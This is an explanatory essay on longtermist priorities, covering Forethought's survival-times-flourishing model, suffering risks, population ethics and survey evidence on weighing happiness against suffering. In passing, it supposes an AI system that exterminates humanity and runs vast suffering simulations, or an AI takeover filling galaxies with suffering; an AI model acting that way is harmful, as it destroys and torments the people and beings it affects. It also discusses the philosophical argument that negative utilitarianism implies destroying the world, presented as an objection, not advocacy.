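# Reducing future suffering and improving the futures in which we survive: how pessimism about the default future changes existential-risk priorities

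## What are the rival aims, and what does each try to change?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists still have to decide which aspects of the future to improve. A donor with a million dollars, for example, might have to choose between three proposals. A team of engineers wants to stockpile protective equipment and develop germ-killing lamps so that no pandemic can wipe out humanity. A research institute wants to study how future technology might produce suffering on a vast scale, and how to prevent it. A policy group wants to work on who will hold power after advanced AI arrives, and what rights AI systems should have if some of them turn out to be conscious.

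A donor who is sure that the future will be excellent as long as people survive will probably fund the engineers. The other proposals attract people who doubt that. They think the default future, the one to expect if nobody makes a special effort to change its long-run course, would be bad, or decent but far short of what is possible. How much such doubts should affect where the money goes depends on a few terms that people in this debate sometimes conflate.

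### The terms and how they overlap

Longtermists mostly compare projects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. Since the future may hold far more people than the present, a project that slightly raises the odds of a good future can have a higher expected value than one that is certain to do modest good today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) takes this reasoning furthest, arguing that effects on the far future matter most when we judge our options.

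Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, which would leave billions of people alive but close off nearly everything humanity might have become. Such a tyranny has to be permanent to count. Bostrom put a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years among the horrors from which humanity could eventually recover.

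His definition also covers much gentler failures, such as an advanced civilisation that achieves only a minuscule part of what it could have. He did not specify how small that part must be for the loss to count as "drastic". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds that the notion is still not completely clear. One open question is whether to measure the catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value.

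S-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, adds that the amount must be significant relative to expected future suffering, so the threshold is higher for someone who expects more suffering. Their example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber everyone now alive by about a million billion to one, but by most accounts humanity would still have fulfilled its potential.

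An s-risk can occur with or without human beings. An AI system with no concern for suffering might exterminate humanity and then run enormous numbers of simulations containing suffering minds, which would be both extinction and an s-risk. Or people might stay in charge and treat digital minds (possible conscious beings that run on computers) roughly as factory farms treat chickens. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. Neither category contains the other, so work to prevent one may do nothing to prevent the other.

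A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, other than one made by preventing an existential catastrophe. According to *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the change must be extremely long-lasting and morally significant, and must not be one that would have happened a bit later anyway. The abolition of slavery might qualify, if historians such as Christopher Leslie Brown are right that it was not inevitable, and if slavery never returns. Preventing those 10²⁵ unhappy lives would also qualify, so some work against s-risks also aims at a trajectory change.

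The usual reason to think a change made now could last is lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists possible lock-ins that could follow the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, including a permanent world government, the legal status of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. People can try to influence what gets locked in, or when, for instance by postponing an irreversible decision until they have thought it through. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* explains that if values lock in at some stage, improving them beforehand could mean better values for millions of years. Lock-in can be good or bad, since it could make permanent either a tyranny or a ban on torturing digital minds.

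### Surviving times flourishing

Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, offers a way to compare these aims on one scale. Its paper *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future as S × F. S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with roughly zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

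The expected value of the future is the chance that we survive (S) times the expected value if we do (F), plus the chance that we don't survive times the expected value if we don't. Extinction has a value of zero on this scale, so the second part drops out and leaves S × F. The best feasible future has a value of 1. Forethought takes this to be a future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own expectations, which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of anything better. "Roughly zero" means within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Forethought also assumes that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving in later centuries, so that chance multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

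Because the two factors multiply, the value of raising one depends on the size of the other. Raising S by one percentage point adds 1% of F to the expected value. Raising F by one point adds 1% of S, since the improvement matters only if we survive. S is a probability and can't be negative, but F can be, because extinction is set at zero and some possible futures are worse than that. Forethought assumes a positive F, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S". The last row of the table drops this assumption, and S is 0.8 in every row.

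| F | Value of the future (S × F) | Effect of one more point of S | Effect of one more point of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.005 | +0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.0005 | +0.008 |
| −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.001 | +0.008 |

When F is 0.5, a point from the engineers is worth about as much as a point from the policy group, so the donor should mostly ask who can deliver one for less money. When F is 0.05, the pandemic work still does good, but only a tenth as much per point, while a point of F is worth as much as before. When F is −0.1, the engineers do harm, because their lamps make a future worse than nothing more likely. Raising F from −0.10 to −0.09 still helps exactly as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

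So better flourishing is worth having whatever one thinks of the default future, while survival is worth having only if F is above zero. This favors work on F, but the table leaves out how hard each factor is to improve. A point of F might be a hundred times harder to gain than a point of S, or nobody might know how to gain one. Forethought concedes that if the case for work on F fails, it is probably because F is too hard to improve. The table also shows only one factor changing at a time, but many projects will change both. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of disaster shelters, which may help humanity survive but also make the future worse in expectation if the people who rebuild have worse values than we do.

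S and F do not line up neatly with the older terms, which causes a good deal of confusion. An existential catastrophe can count as a failure of survival or as a loss of flourishing, depending on the value of the future it leads to. If life under the permanent tyranny is worth almost nothing on balance, the tyranny is a failure of survival in Forethought's sense. If the tyranny produces misery on a vast scale, its value is far below zero, and it lowers F. An AI takeover that fills galaxies with suffering also lowers F. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) accordingly counts s-risks as a matter of flourishing, not survival.

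At the other end of the scale, a civilisation stuck forever at 5% of what it could be counts as having survived under the formula, though Bostrom might well say that something had drastically curtailed its potential. Some of the dispute over whether existential risk deserves its traditional priority is therefore about what counts as an existential risk. Even human extinction would not automatically be a failure of S, because Forethought's scale measures how Earth-originating intelligent life changes the value of the universe, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out.

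F also bundles together two things that a pessimist will want to separate. Thomas Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, used three factors where Forethought has two. For each period of time *t* he multiplied the probability *P* that civilisation gets that far, the number *N* of morally relevant beings who would then exist, and the average value *Q* of their lives, and he summed over all periods:

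V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

A small, happy population that never leaves Earth can have the same low F as a huge, mediocre civilisation spread across the stars, because the first has a low *N* and the second a low *Q*. Only *Q* can make F negative, and when it does, a larger population makes the outcome worse, as does longer survival. Someone who expects lives to be miserable on average should therefore dread space settlement because it would allow a much larger population, which is the same reason most longtermists hope for it.

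### Two kinds of pessimism

Pessimism about the default future can therefore mean two different things. Some pessimists think that future would be bad on balance, which Sittler calls future-pessimism. On that view, F is negative, and the donor should decline the pandemic proposal and spend the money on making the future less bad, above all on preventing its worst forms.

Pessimism about the future does not imply that one should try to cause extinction. Sittler points out that doing so would strongly violate the preferences of a great many people, and that pessimists would do better to cooperate with them. If one camp works to raise the risk of extinction and the other works to lower it, part of their efforts cancels out. Both would gain by putting that part into raising *Q*, which they both want. Enough work on the quality of the future could also lift a negative F above zero, which would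 make survival worth protecting.

Whether someone belongs to this camp depends as much on their values as on their forecasts. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Suppose two people expect a thousand units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one of them thinks one unit of happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, she expects a very good future. If the other thinks it takes ten thousand, he expects a very bad one. They disagree about the sign of F despite making the same forecast.

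Other pessimists think the future will probably be good but fall far short of what it could be. MacAskill puts the chance that we survive this century above 80%, and the value of the future we then get below 10% of the best feasible one. Life in that future need not be grim. He thinks the step from today's world to a similar society without its glaring flaws, and with plenty of everything people now want, may be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. For someone with this view, the pandemic proposal is still a good one, but the policy group might do more good with other work. The work MacAskill considers promising includes preventing a small group of people from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital minds. He claims only that such work is roughly comparable in priority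 to work on survival.

Both camps want to raise F, one mainly by preventing the worst futures and the other mainly by making the very best ones more likely. They can agree to fund the policy group, since rules about digital minds affect both vast suffering and vast achievement, but they can't agree on whether to fund the engineers.

Nor does one have to be a future-pessimist to put s-risks first. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself, if it weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, expects more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. (It rejects the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested, and it thinks the median future less likely to be positive than the average, because most of the expected happiness sits in a few unlikely and very happy scenarios.)

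An invented example shows how this can be consistent. If survival leads nine times in ten to a future worth 0.2 and one time in ten to a future worth −0.5, F is 0.13, which is above zero. If S is 0.8, eliminating every threat to survival would add 0.026 to the value of the future. Turning the bad futures into ones worth 0.2 would add 0.056. A donor with these beliefs is glad that humanity will probably survive, and still has reason to fund the research institute if it has a comparable chance of success.

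The Center thinks it might, because few people work on the problem and because avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes is arguably easier than achieving the narrower goal of an excellent one. The second reason is plausible but is not evidence, and a donor who doubts it could accept every number above and still fund the engineers.

### How the aims came apart

The early case for survival largely assumed that F was positive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. He argued that safety still matters far more than speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He therefore reduced the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!". He acknowledged assuming that the future lives would be worthwhile,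 but considered this a modest assumption, since people commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued for the same priority with a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome.

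In the same year, Nick Beckstead defended a broader aim in his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that what matters most in expectation is the general trajectory of our descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. People could shape that trajectory by preventing existential catastrophe, by making other kinds of lasting change, or through the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds. Sittler notes that Beckstead did not strongly prefer any of these approaches.

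The concern with suffering arose separately. Brian Tomasik had written about risks of astronomical future suffering, and in 2016 Althaus and Gloor made the idea the basis of an argument about priorities. They objected that people used "existential risk" as if it meant extinction and ignored how good or bad the surviving future would be. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then introduced a wide readership to the idea that we can help the future through survival, which adds to the quantity of future life, or through trajectory change, which adds to its quality. The Better Futures series followed in August 2025. It starts from S × F and, by its own description, is mostly about making good futures better rather than avoiding those that are worse than nothing. In April 2026, MacAskill (2026) reposted *The Basic Case for Better Futures* in full for the Effective Altruism Forum's Better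 Futures Highlight Week.

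## How much should suffering count against happiness?

Whether F is positive or negative depends partly on how much suffering counts against happiness, and philosophers disagree about this. Some count the two equally, while others think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering.

Suppose an oracle tells the donor that a trillion people will live in the future. Of these, 999 billion will have happy lives and one billion will have dreadful lives, in agony from start to finish. On a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, each happy life scores +10 and each dreadful life scores −1,000. Happy people also suffer, for example from toothaches and bereavements, so their +10 consists of 11 units of happiness minus 1 unit of suffering.

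### Five verdicts on the same future

Symmetric total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and let a unit of happiness cancel a unit of suffering. People with a weakly asymmetric view do the same sum, but first multiply the welfare of bad lives by some number X.

The Asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the part about happy lives in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

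Lexical views give happy lives some value, but treat some suffering as so bad that no amount of happiness elsewhere can outweigh it. The name comes from dictionary order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.

| View | Score per thousand lives | When the verdict changes |
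|---|---|---|
| Symmetric total utilitarianism | +8,990 | Turns negative at ten dreadful lives per thousand |
| Weak asymmetry, with X = 3 | +6,990 | Turns negative when X reaches 10 |
| The Asymmetry | −1,000 | Rises to zero only if nobody's life is miserable |
| Lexical view | Below zero, whatever the happy lives add | Turns positive if no life falls below the threshold |
| Negative utilitarianism | −1,999 | Rises to zero only if nobody suffers at all |

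On the symmetric and weakly asymmetric views, whether a person should be glad of the future depends on two numbers. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* calls them the N-ratio, which is the weight she gives suffering relative to happiness, and the E-ratio, which is how much bad she expects per unit of good. She should be glad of the future if their product is less than 1. Here the E-ratio is about 0.1, so the break-even N-ratio is about 10. The threshold also depends on which suffering she weights. If she weights every painful moment, including the toothaches of happy people, the future turns bad at a weight of about 5.5.

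The other three views depend much less on proportions. A single life of agony among a trillion happy ones is enough for a negative verdict if it falls below the lexical threshold. A larger future is more likely to contain such a life, so these views diverge most from the symmetric one when the future is vast. The strict negative utilitarian also differs in where she finds the badness, since half the suffering she counts in this future is in the happy lives.

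The Asymmetry does not obviously commit anyone to welcoming extinction. Philosophers such as Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel dispute that it does, and someone who accepts the Asymmetry can have other reasons to want humanity to continue.

### Why a heavier weight is not enough

Someone who cares especially about suffering might just pick a large X and stop there. The main argument for going further starts from a puzzle about large populations. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that if we add up welfare, some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers have come to accept it. Gustaf Arrhenius drew attention to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept.

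In world A, a million people have wonderful lives, worth +100 each, and nobody ever suffers. In world B, two million people live in agony, at −1,000 each, and everyone else has a life barely worth living, at +0.01. World A totals 100 million. The agony in world B totals −2 billion, but 210 billion of the barely worthwhile lives would raise B's total to 100 million as well. If there are any more of them, a symmetric utilitarian has to call B the better world.

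Setting X at 10 raises the number of barely worthwhile lives required to about two trillion, and setting it at a million raises the number to about 200,000 trillion. No finite weight blocks the conclusion, because defenders of world B can always add more lives.

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has turned discomfort with world B into a principle, which he calls Perfection Dominance. The argument for a suffering-focused view then runs as follows:

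1. Take a world where nobody experiences anything bad and everyone's life is as good as you like. It is no worse than a world with any number of beings who experience nothing but extreme suffering, whoever else lives there. (This is Perfection Dominance.)
2. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, and one simply adds up the value of lives, then some world of the second kind is better than the perfect one.
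3. So either some suffering is beyond what happiness can outweigh, or simple addition is the wrong way to value a population.

Someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting premise 1, since nobody in Parfit's vast, drab population has a life of pure suffering. Replacing happiness with beauty, knowledge or virtue does not help, because World B seems no more acceptable if each of its 210 billion extra people contributes a little beauty instead of a little pleasure. Requiring intense happiness to outweigh intense suffering hardly improves B either, since the tormented people could then be joined by a great many others whose lives contain intense joy and very slightly less intense misery.

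A utilitarian should resist Premise 1. It comes close to saying that numbers can't compensate for agony, which won't seem obvious to someone who has thought hard about large numbers and decided that they can. Arrhenius has also proved that several principles about populations, each very hard to deny by itself, can't all be true. Symmetric views give up one of them and suffering-focused views give up another. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a serious problem for the symmetric view, but every other view in population ethics also has to give up something plausible.

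### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a lexical view without mentioning perfect worlds. His argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of people in lifelong agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of people whose lives are only just not worth living. The second is that adding any number of happy people to the world makes things worse overall if enough people with slightly bad lives are added alongside them.

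He also makes three structural assumptions. The first is that any two populations can be compared. The second is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that a comparison between two populations does not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected.

The first step of the proof shows that if ten billion lives of agony are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, then so is one life of agony. Suppose that one life of agony were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Then two lives of agony would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad lives, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any other number in place of a thousand.

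For any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives together. So no number of happy lives can make up for one life of agony.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this, but examines what we would have to accept if we rejected it. He considers it plausible that some populations cannot be compared, but dropping the assumption that they all can only weakens the result. There would then be some fixed number of lives of agony that could not be compensated for, perhaps the ten billion in the premise. At that threshold, the result would not apply to the oracle's future, which has one billion such lives, but it would apply to a future a hundred times as large. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸.

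That leaves rejecting one of the two main premises. A total utilitarian rejects the one about agony, and accepts that a large enough number of slightly disappointing lives is worse than ten billion people being tortured. The alternative is to hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives that are barely not worth living. A precise version gives each life two scores, one for deep goods and bads, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial ones, which only breaks ties. This seems the more comfortable option, although people living slightly bad lives might object that their lives count only as a tie-breaker, however many of them there are.

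Some defenders of lexical views appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. A few citizens leave when they find out, and many readers sympathise. But Mogensen thinks we are responding to the wrong done to the child and the wish to have no part in it. Leaving doesn't help the child. When he imagines the child in a distant country, unconnected with the city except that rescuing her would destroy it, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too small to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his own reaction stays the same in a similar case, so the story does little to resolve the disagreement.

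### A ceiling on goodness and no floor under badness

One can reach an even bleaker verdict without a special theory of suffering. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi ask readers to imagine a hundred billion people living wonderfully happy and free lives, in peace, with the Earth restored to a natural paradise. On a common-sense view, one should not trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better one might be. This suggests that goodness has an upper limit and that this fairly modest utopia is not far below it.

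The simplest way to build in a limit is to add up everyone's welfare and pass the total through a function *f* that always rises but levels off:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This does not avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because *f* always rises, so the world with the larger total still ranks higher. It does change how one should gamble, because extra happiness is worth less and less as the total approaches the limit.

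It is much less natural to think that badness levels off in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the solar system will be filled with beings in excruciating pain. Using a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the number of victims ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, one should use the technology only if the chance of the larger number is below one in ten. (The paper attaches the one-in-ten figure to the chance of a painless end, which seems to be a slip.) Most people would be at least that cautious. And however bad such a future is to begin with, it seems one could make it twice as bad by adding many more victims.

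Put the two ideas together and survival becomes very hard to justify. Give the modest utopia a value of 1, close to the limit, and suppose that a hell of the same size is at least as bad as the utopia is good. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. A civilisation that devoted all of them to producing misery would have a value of about −10²². If *q* is the probability of that outcome, and everything else goes as well as possible, the expected value of survival is

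(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

which is negative when *q* is greater than about 1 in 10²². That is roughly the chance of tossing a fair coin 73 times and getting heads every time. Nobody can plausibly be that sure that the worst will not happen.

The exact figure is not important. Strictly, refusing the 0.1% gamble implies only that no future is more than a thousand times as good as the modest utopia. Raising the ceiling to a thousand moves the threshold to 1 in 10¹⁹, which is still far below any credible estimate.

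MacAskill and Assadi use this as a reason to doubt the ceiling, not to welcome extinction. A ceiling also makes the value of what we do now depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets, which seems irrelevant. A main reason philosophers like ceilings is that they stop tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision, but if there is no limit on badness, tiny chances of enormous horrors dominate instead. Someone who refuses to let a 1 in 10²² chance govern her choices can resist the conclusion, but she then needs a different theory of how to act under risk.

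### Would it be right to destroy the world?

The most famous objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies we ought to kill everyone. Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Smart imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, the ruler would have a duty to use that power. Toby Ord, in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, added that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means".

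Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians too should kill everyone if the victims' replacements would have more welfare in total. Suppose someone could bring about the oracle's trillion-person future only by killing everybody alive today. A symmetric utilitarian ought to do it because the gain is enormous, while a negative utilitarian ought to refuse because a billion of the replacements would live in agony. Knutsson concludes that the world-destruction argument is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

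He is right that the objection is partly an objection to letting totals decide whom to kill. But the two theories are not equally exposed. The traditional utilitarian needs a supply of better replacements, or a future that is bad on balance, whereas the negative utilitarian needs only a future with more suffering in it than the killing would cause. Knutsson says it is unclear what it means for one theory to recommend killing everyone in "fewer" scenarios, which is fair. One can still ask how likely each theory's conditions are to hold in the real world, and the negative utilitarian's are far more likely. (The practical reasons against attempting anything of the kind are strong on all these views.)

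Someone can care mainly about suffering without accepting this implication. One way is to forbid killing, whatever the totals of happiness and suffering. Socrethics, a website on the ethics of suffering, describes philosophers who require any attempt to improve the world to respect human rights. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen notes that the lexical view concerns which outcomes are better, not what anyone ought to do. Its threshold might also be so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it, but the view would then hardly matter to choices about the future.

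Ord also thought that negative utilitarianism had little support among philosophers. Knutsson's *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"* (2016) and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* dispute this. They can cite J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", Clark Wolf, and Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family. But that family is broad, and Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorse the world-destruction argument against its strictest version. We can learn little either way from counting supporters, especially if, as the Center suggests, philosophers have social and professional reasons to keep quiet about such dark views.

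A better objection, from Ord, is that negative utilitarianism can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose we could each have either a life of 95% happiness and 5% mild pain or a life of blank calm. Nearly all of us would choose the first, but a strict negative utilitarian has to rank the second higher. Some defenders reply that happiness matters only because it relieves or distracts from dissatisfaction, so a person who is truly calm lacks nothing. This view is coherent, but it implies that people who prefer the happier life are mistaken about their own good.

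A lexical view with a high threshold does not have this problem, because mild pain falls below the threshold and happiness can still outweigh it. One proposal is to set the threshold at suffering so bad that the person enduring it would not, at that moment, agree to go on in exchange for anything later.

### Small steps and small risks

Any such threshold is open to an argument from continuity. If one person is in agony, it would surely be worse for a thousand people to suffer agony that was 1% less intense, and worse again for a million people to suffer pain 1% less intense than that. After 500 such steps, an enormous number of people feel pain less than a hundredth as strong as the original agony. If every step makes things worse, then all those mild pains together are worse than the original agony, and no threshold exists. Anyone defending a threshold has to identify a step where a 1%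 difference in intensity matters more than any number of people.

Defenders of lexical views reply that the same kind of reasoning leads to absurdity elsewhere. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a devil at a deathbed who repeatedly offers the dying person a vastly longer life in return for slightly lower odds of getting it. Each trade seems worthwhile, but whoever accepts them all ends up with almost no chance of surviving the night. Many people conclude that at least one trade must be a mistake, despite appearances. If so, the steps from agony to mild pain may include a mistake too. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of a threshold, but it does not help to find one, and it will not persuade anyone who would accept all the devil's trades.

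Risk seems a bigger problem for lexical views than the world-destruction argument, since every decision about the long-term future is a decision under risk. Driving a friend to a party very slightly raises the chance that somebody burns to death in a crash. If no amount of enjoyment can outweigh such a death, one option is to hold that no amount can justify even a tiny probability of it, but then nobody should ever drive to a party. The other is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but a billion drives that each fall below the cutoff will together make several such deaths almost certain. Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that lexical theories can't handle risk without absurdities of this sort. Philosophers have proposed repairs, though none that everyone accepts.

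### Are the intuitions reliable?

Both sides rely heavily on intuition, and each has tried to explain away the other's intuitions. Critics of suffering-focused views appeal to scope neglect, our tendency to ignore the size of a problem. In one well-known study, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Similarly, people who feel that no number of happy lives could make up for extreme suffering may just be unable to picture a trillion happy lives. But scope neglect should also make us underrate a billion lives of agony, so it supports the critics less clearly than they suggest.

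MacAskill and Assadi observe that it is much easier to cause a human being terrible pain than rapturous joy. They attribute this to evolution, since an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute, but nothing that happens in a minute can improve that future by a comparable amount. Other kinds of beings might be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains. If so, our sense that torture outweighs any pleasure may be accurate for humans but a poor guide to a future full of different minds.

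Suffering-focused writers, in turn, give reasons why people might be biased towards thinking that happiness outweighs suffering. Creatures who did not think life worth its pains would have left fewer descendants. When people accept suffering for the sake of something good, that good often prevents other suffering, so their choice is weak evidence about whether happiness in itself outweighs suffering. It is also unpleasant to tell others that one's parents did harm by having children. All these explanations are plausible, but none shows what an unbiased person would conclude.

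### What survey respondents think

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on 5,776 people. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of a thousand people, each either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who answered the same question about the share of happy time in a single life gave nearly the same figure, 75%.

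Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the team ran two follow-up studies. In one, 356 people used a scale from −100 to +100. They required 72% of people to be happy when both the happiness and the suffering were extreme, and about 65% when both were mild. In the other, 278 people first accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer then fell to 62% for a population and 60% for a life, or about 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and more than a third of participants said 50% or 51%. So part of the original three-to-one ratio came from people imagining suffering that was more intense than the happiness, and many people weigh the two almost equally when their intensity is the same.

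Participants also did not accept the Asymmetry. When 157 people considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, they rated a very happy addition as an improvement (5.06 on a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means much better) and a very unhappy one as about equally harmful (3.08). In a second experiment, 369 people gave similarly balanced ratings for both an empty world and a world of ten billion. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of respondents thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's decision to have it.

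People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered pressing a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give pleasure to ten others. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. But someone can refuse to hurt a person without judging that the resulting world would be worse. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the experiments, worried that people who call a new happy life good may be thinking of the parents. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the finding against the Asymmetry, because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between.

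Participants weighed happiness and suffering less equally when the populations were larger. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, whose inhabitants were either all happy or all unhappy. A rating above 4 meant a preference for the larger civilisation.

| Sizes compared | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
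| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

As the numbers rose, participants cared more about keeping unhappy civilisations small and less about making happy ones large. At a billion, they preferred the smaller happy civilisation, whereas scope neglect alone would have left them indifferent, with a rating of 4. Some of the drop in support for larger happy civilisations reflects a general dislike of crowds, since ratings for civilisations of neutral people also fell, even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation. Still, participants seem to have seen a limit to how good a larger happy population could be, but no limit to how bad a larger unhappy one could be.

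The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* relies on this asymmetry in reaction to scale. The simple exchange rates give its conclusion less support. A person who requires three units of happiness for each unit of suffering would still welcome the oracle's future until dreadful lives were more than three times as common. Participants' answers are also too unstable to be strong evidence by themselves. In the same team's research, some participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if that raised the average, and their preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers asked them to reflect.

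## Is human survival good in expectation?

Whatever weight a donor gives to suffering, she also needs a forecast to tell whether F is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) tried to supply one in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare in the ordinary symmetric way. They use "a future with humanity" to mean one in which our descendants settle space, since nearly everyone who might ever live would live in such a future.

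They begin by extrapolating from the lives of people and animals today, which gives no clear answer. They then argue that our descendants will probably want much of what we would want after careful reflection. They add that a worse civilisation may replace us if we go extinct, and that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They conclude that reducing extinction risk looks anywhere from neutral to extremely good, depending on one's moral view.

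Anthony DiGiovanni, who proposed Perfection Dominance, answered them at length in 2021. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues did so later as an exercise in "red teaming", attacking a claim to find its weak points. All five were fairly new to the subject and had committed to their side before doing most of the research.

### If the future resembles the present

Most people seem to find their lives worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that in nearly every country more than half of people say they are very happy or rather happy. When researchers asked Americans how they felt at various moments of the day, their answers averaged 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of American deaths.

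DiGiovanni agrees that people seem to be getting happier, but such figures are a shaky guide to the neutral point between a good life and a bad one. The Gallup World Poll, a main source for comparisons between countries, leaves out people in institutions, such as prisoners and psychiatric patients. Suicide rates mislead too, because evolution gave us a strong urge to live, religions condemn suicide, and many unhappy people stay alive to spare their families. People with depression kill themselves at 10 to 25 times the usual rate, which shows that suicide rates rise with misery, but not how bad a life has to be before someone ends it. Still, if humans were the only beings who mattered, extrapolating the trend in happiness would suggest a fairly good future on a symmetric view.

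But they are a tiny minority. For every person alive there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about ten thousand wild vertebrates, and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and think their lives are probably bad on average. Chickens bred for meat may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't carry their weight. Many pigs, hens and calves spend weeks in spaces where they can hardly move. *Compassion by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as worse than never being born, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and even meat chickens as better. Other experts disagree, especially about the meat chickens.

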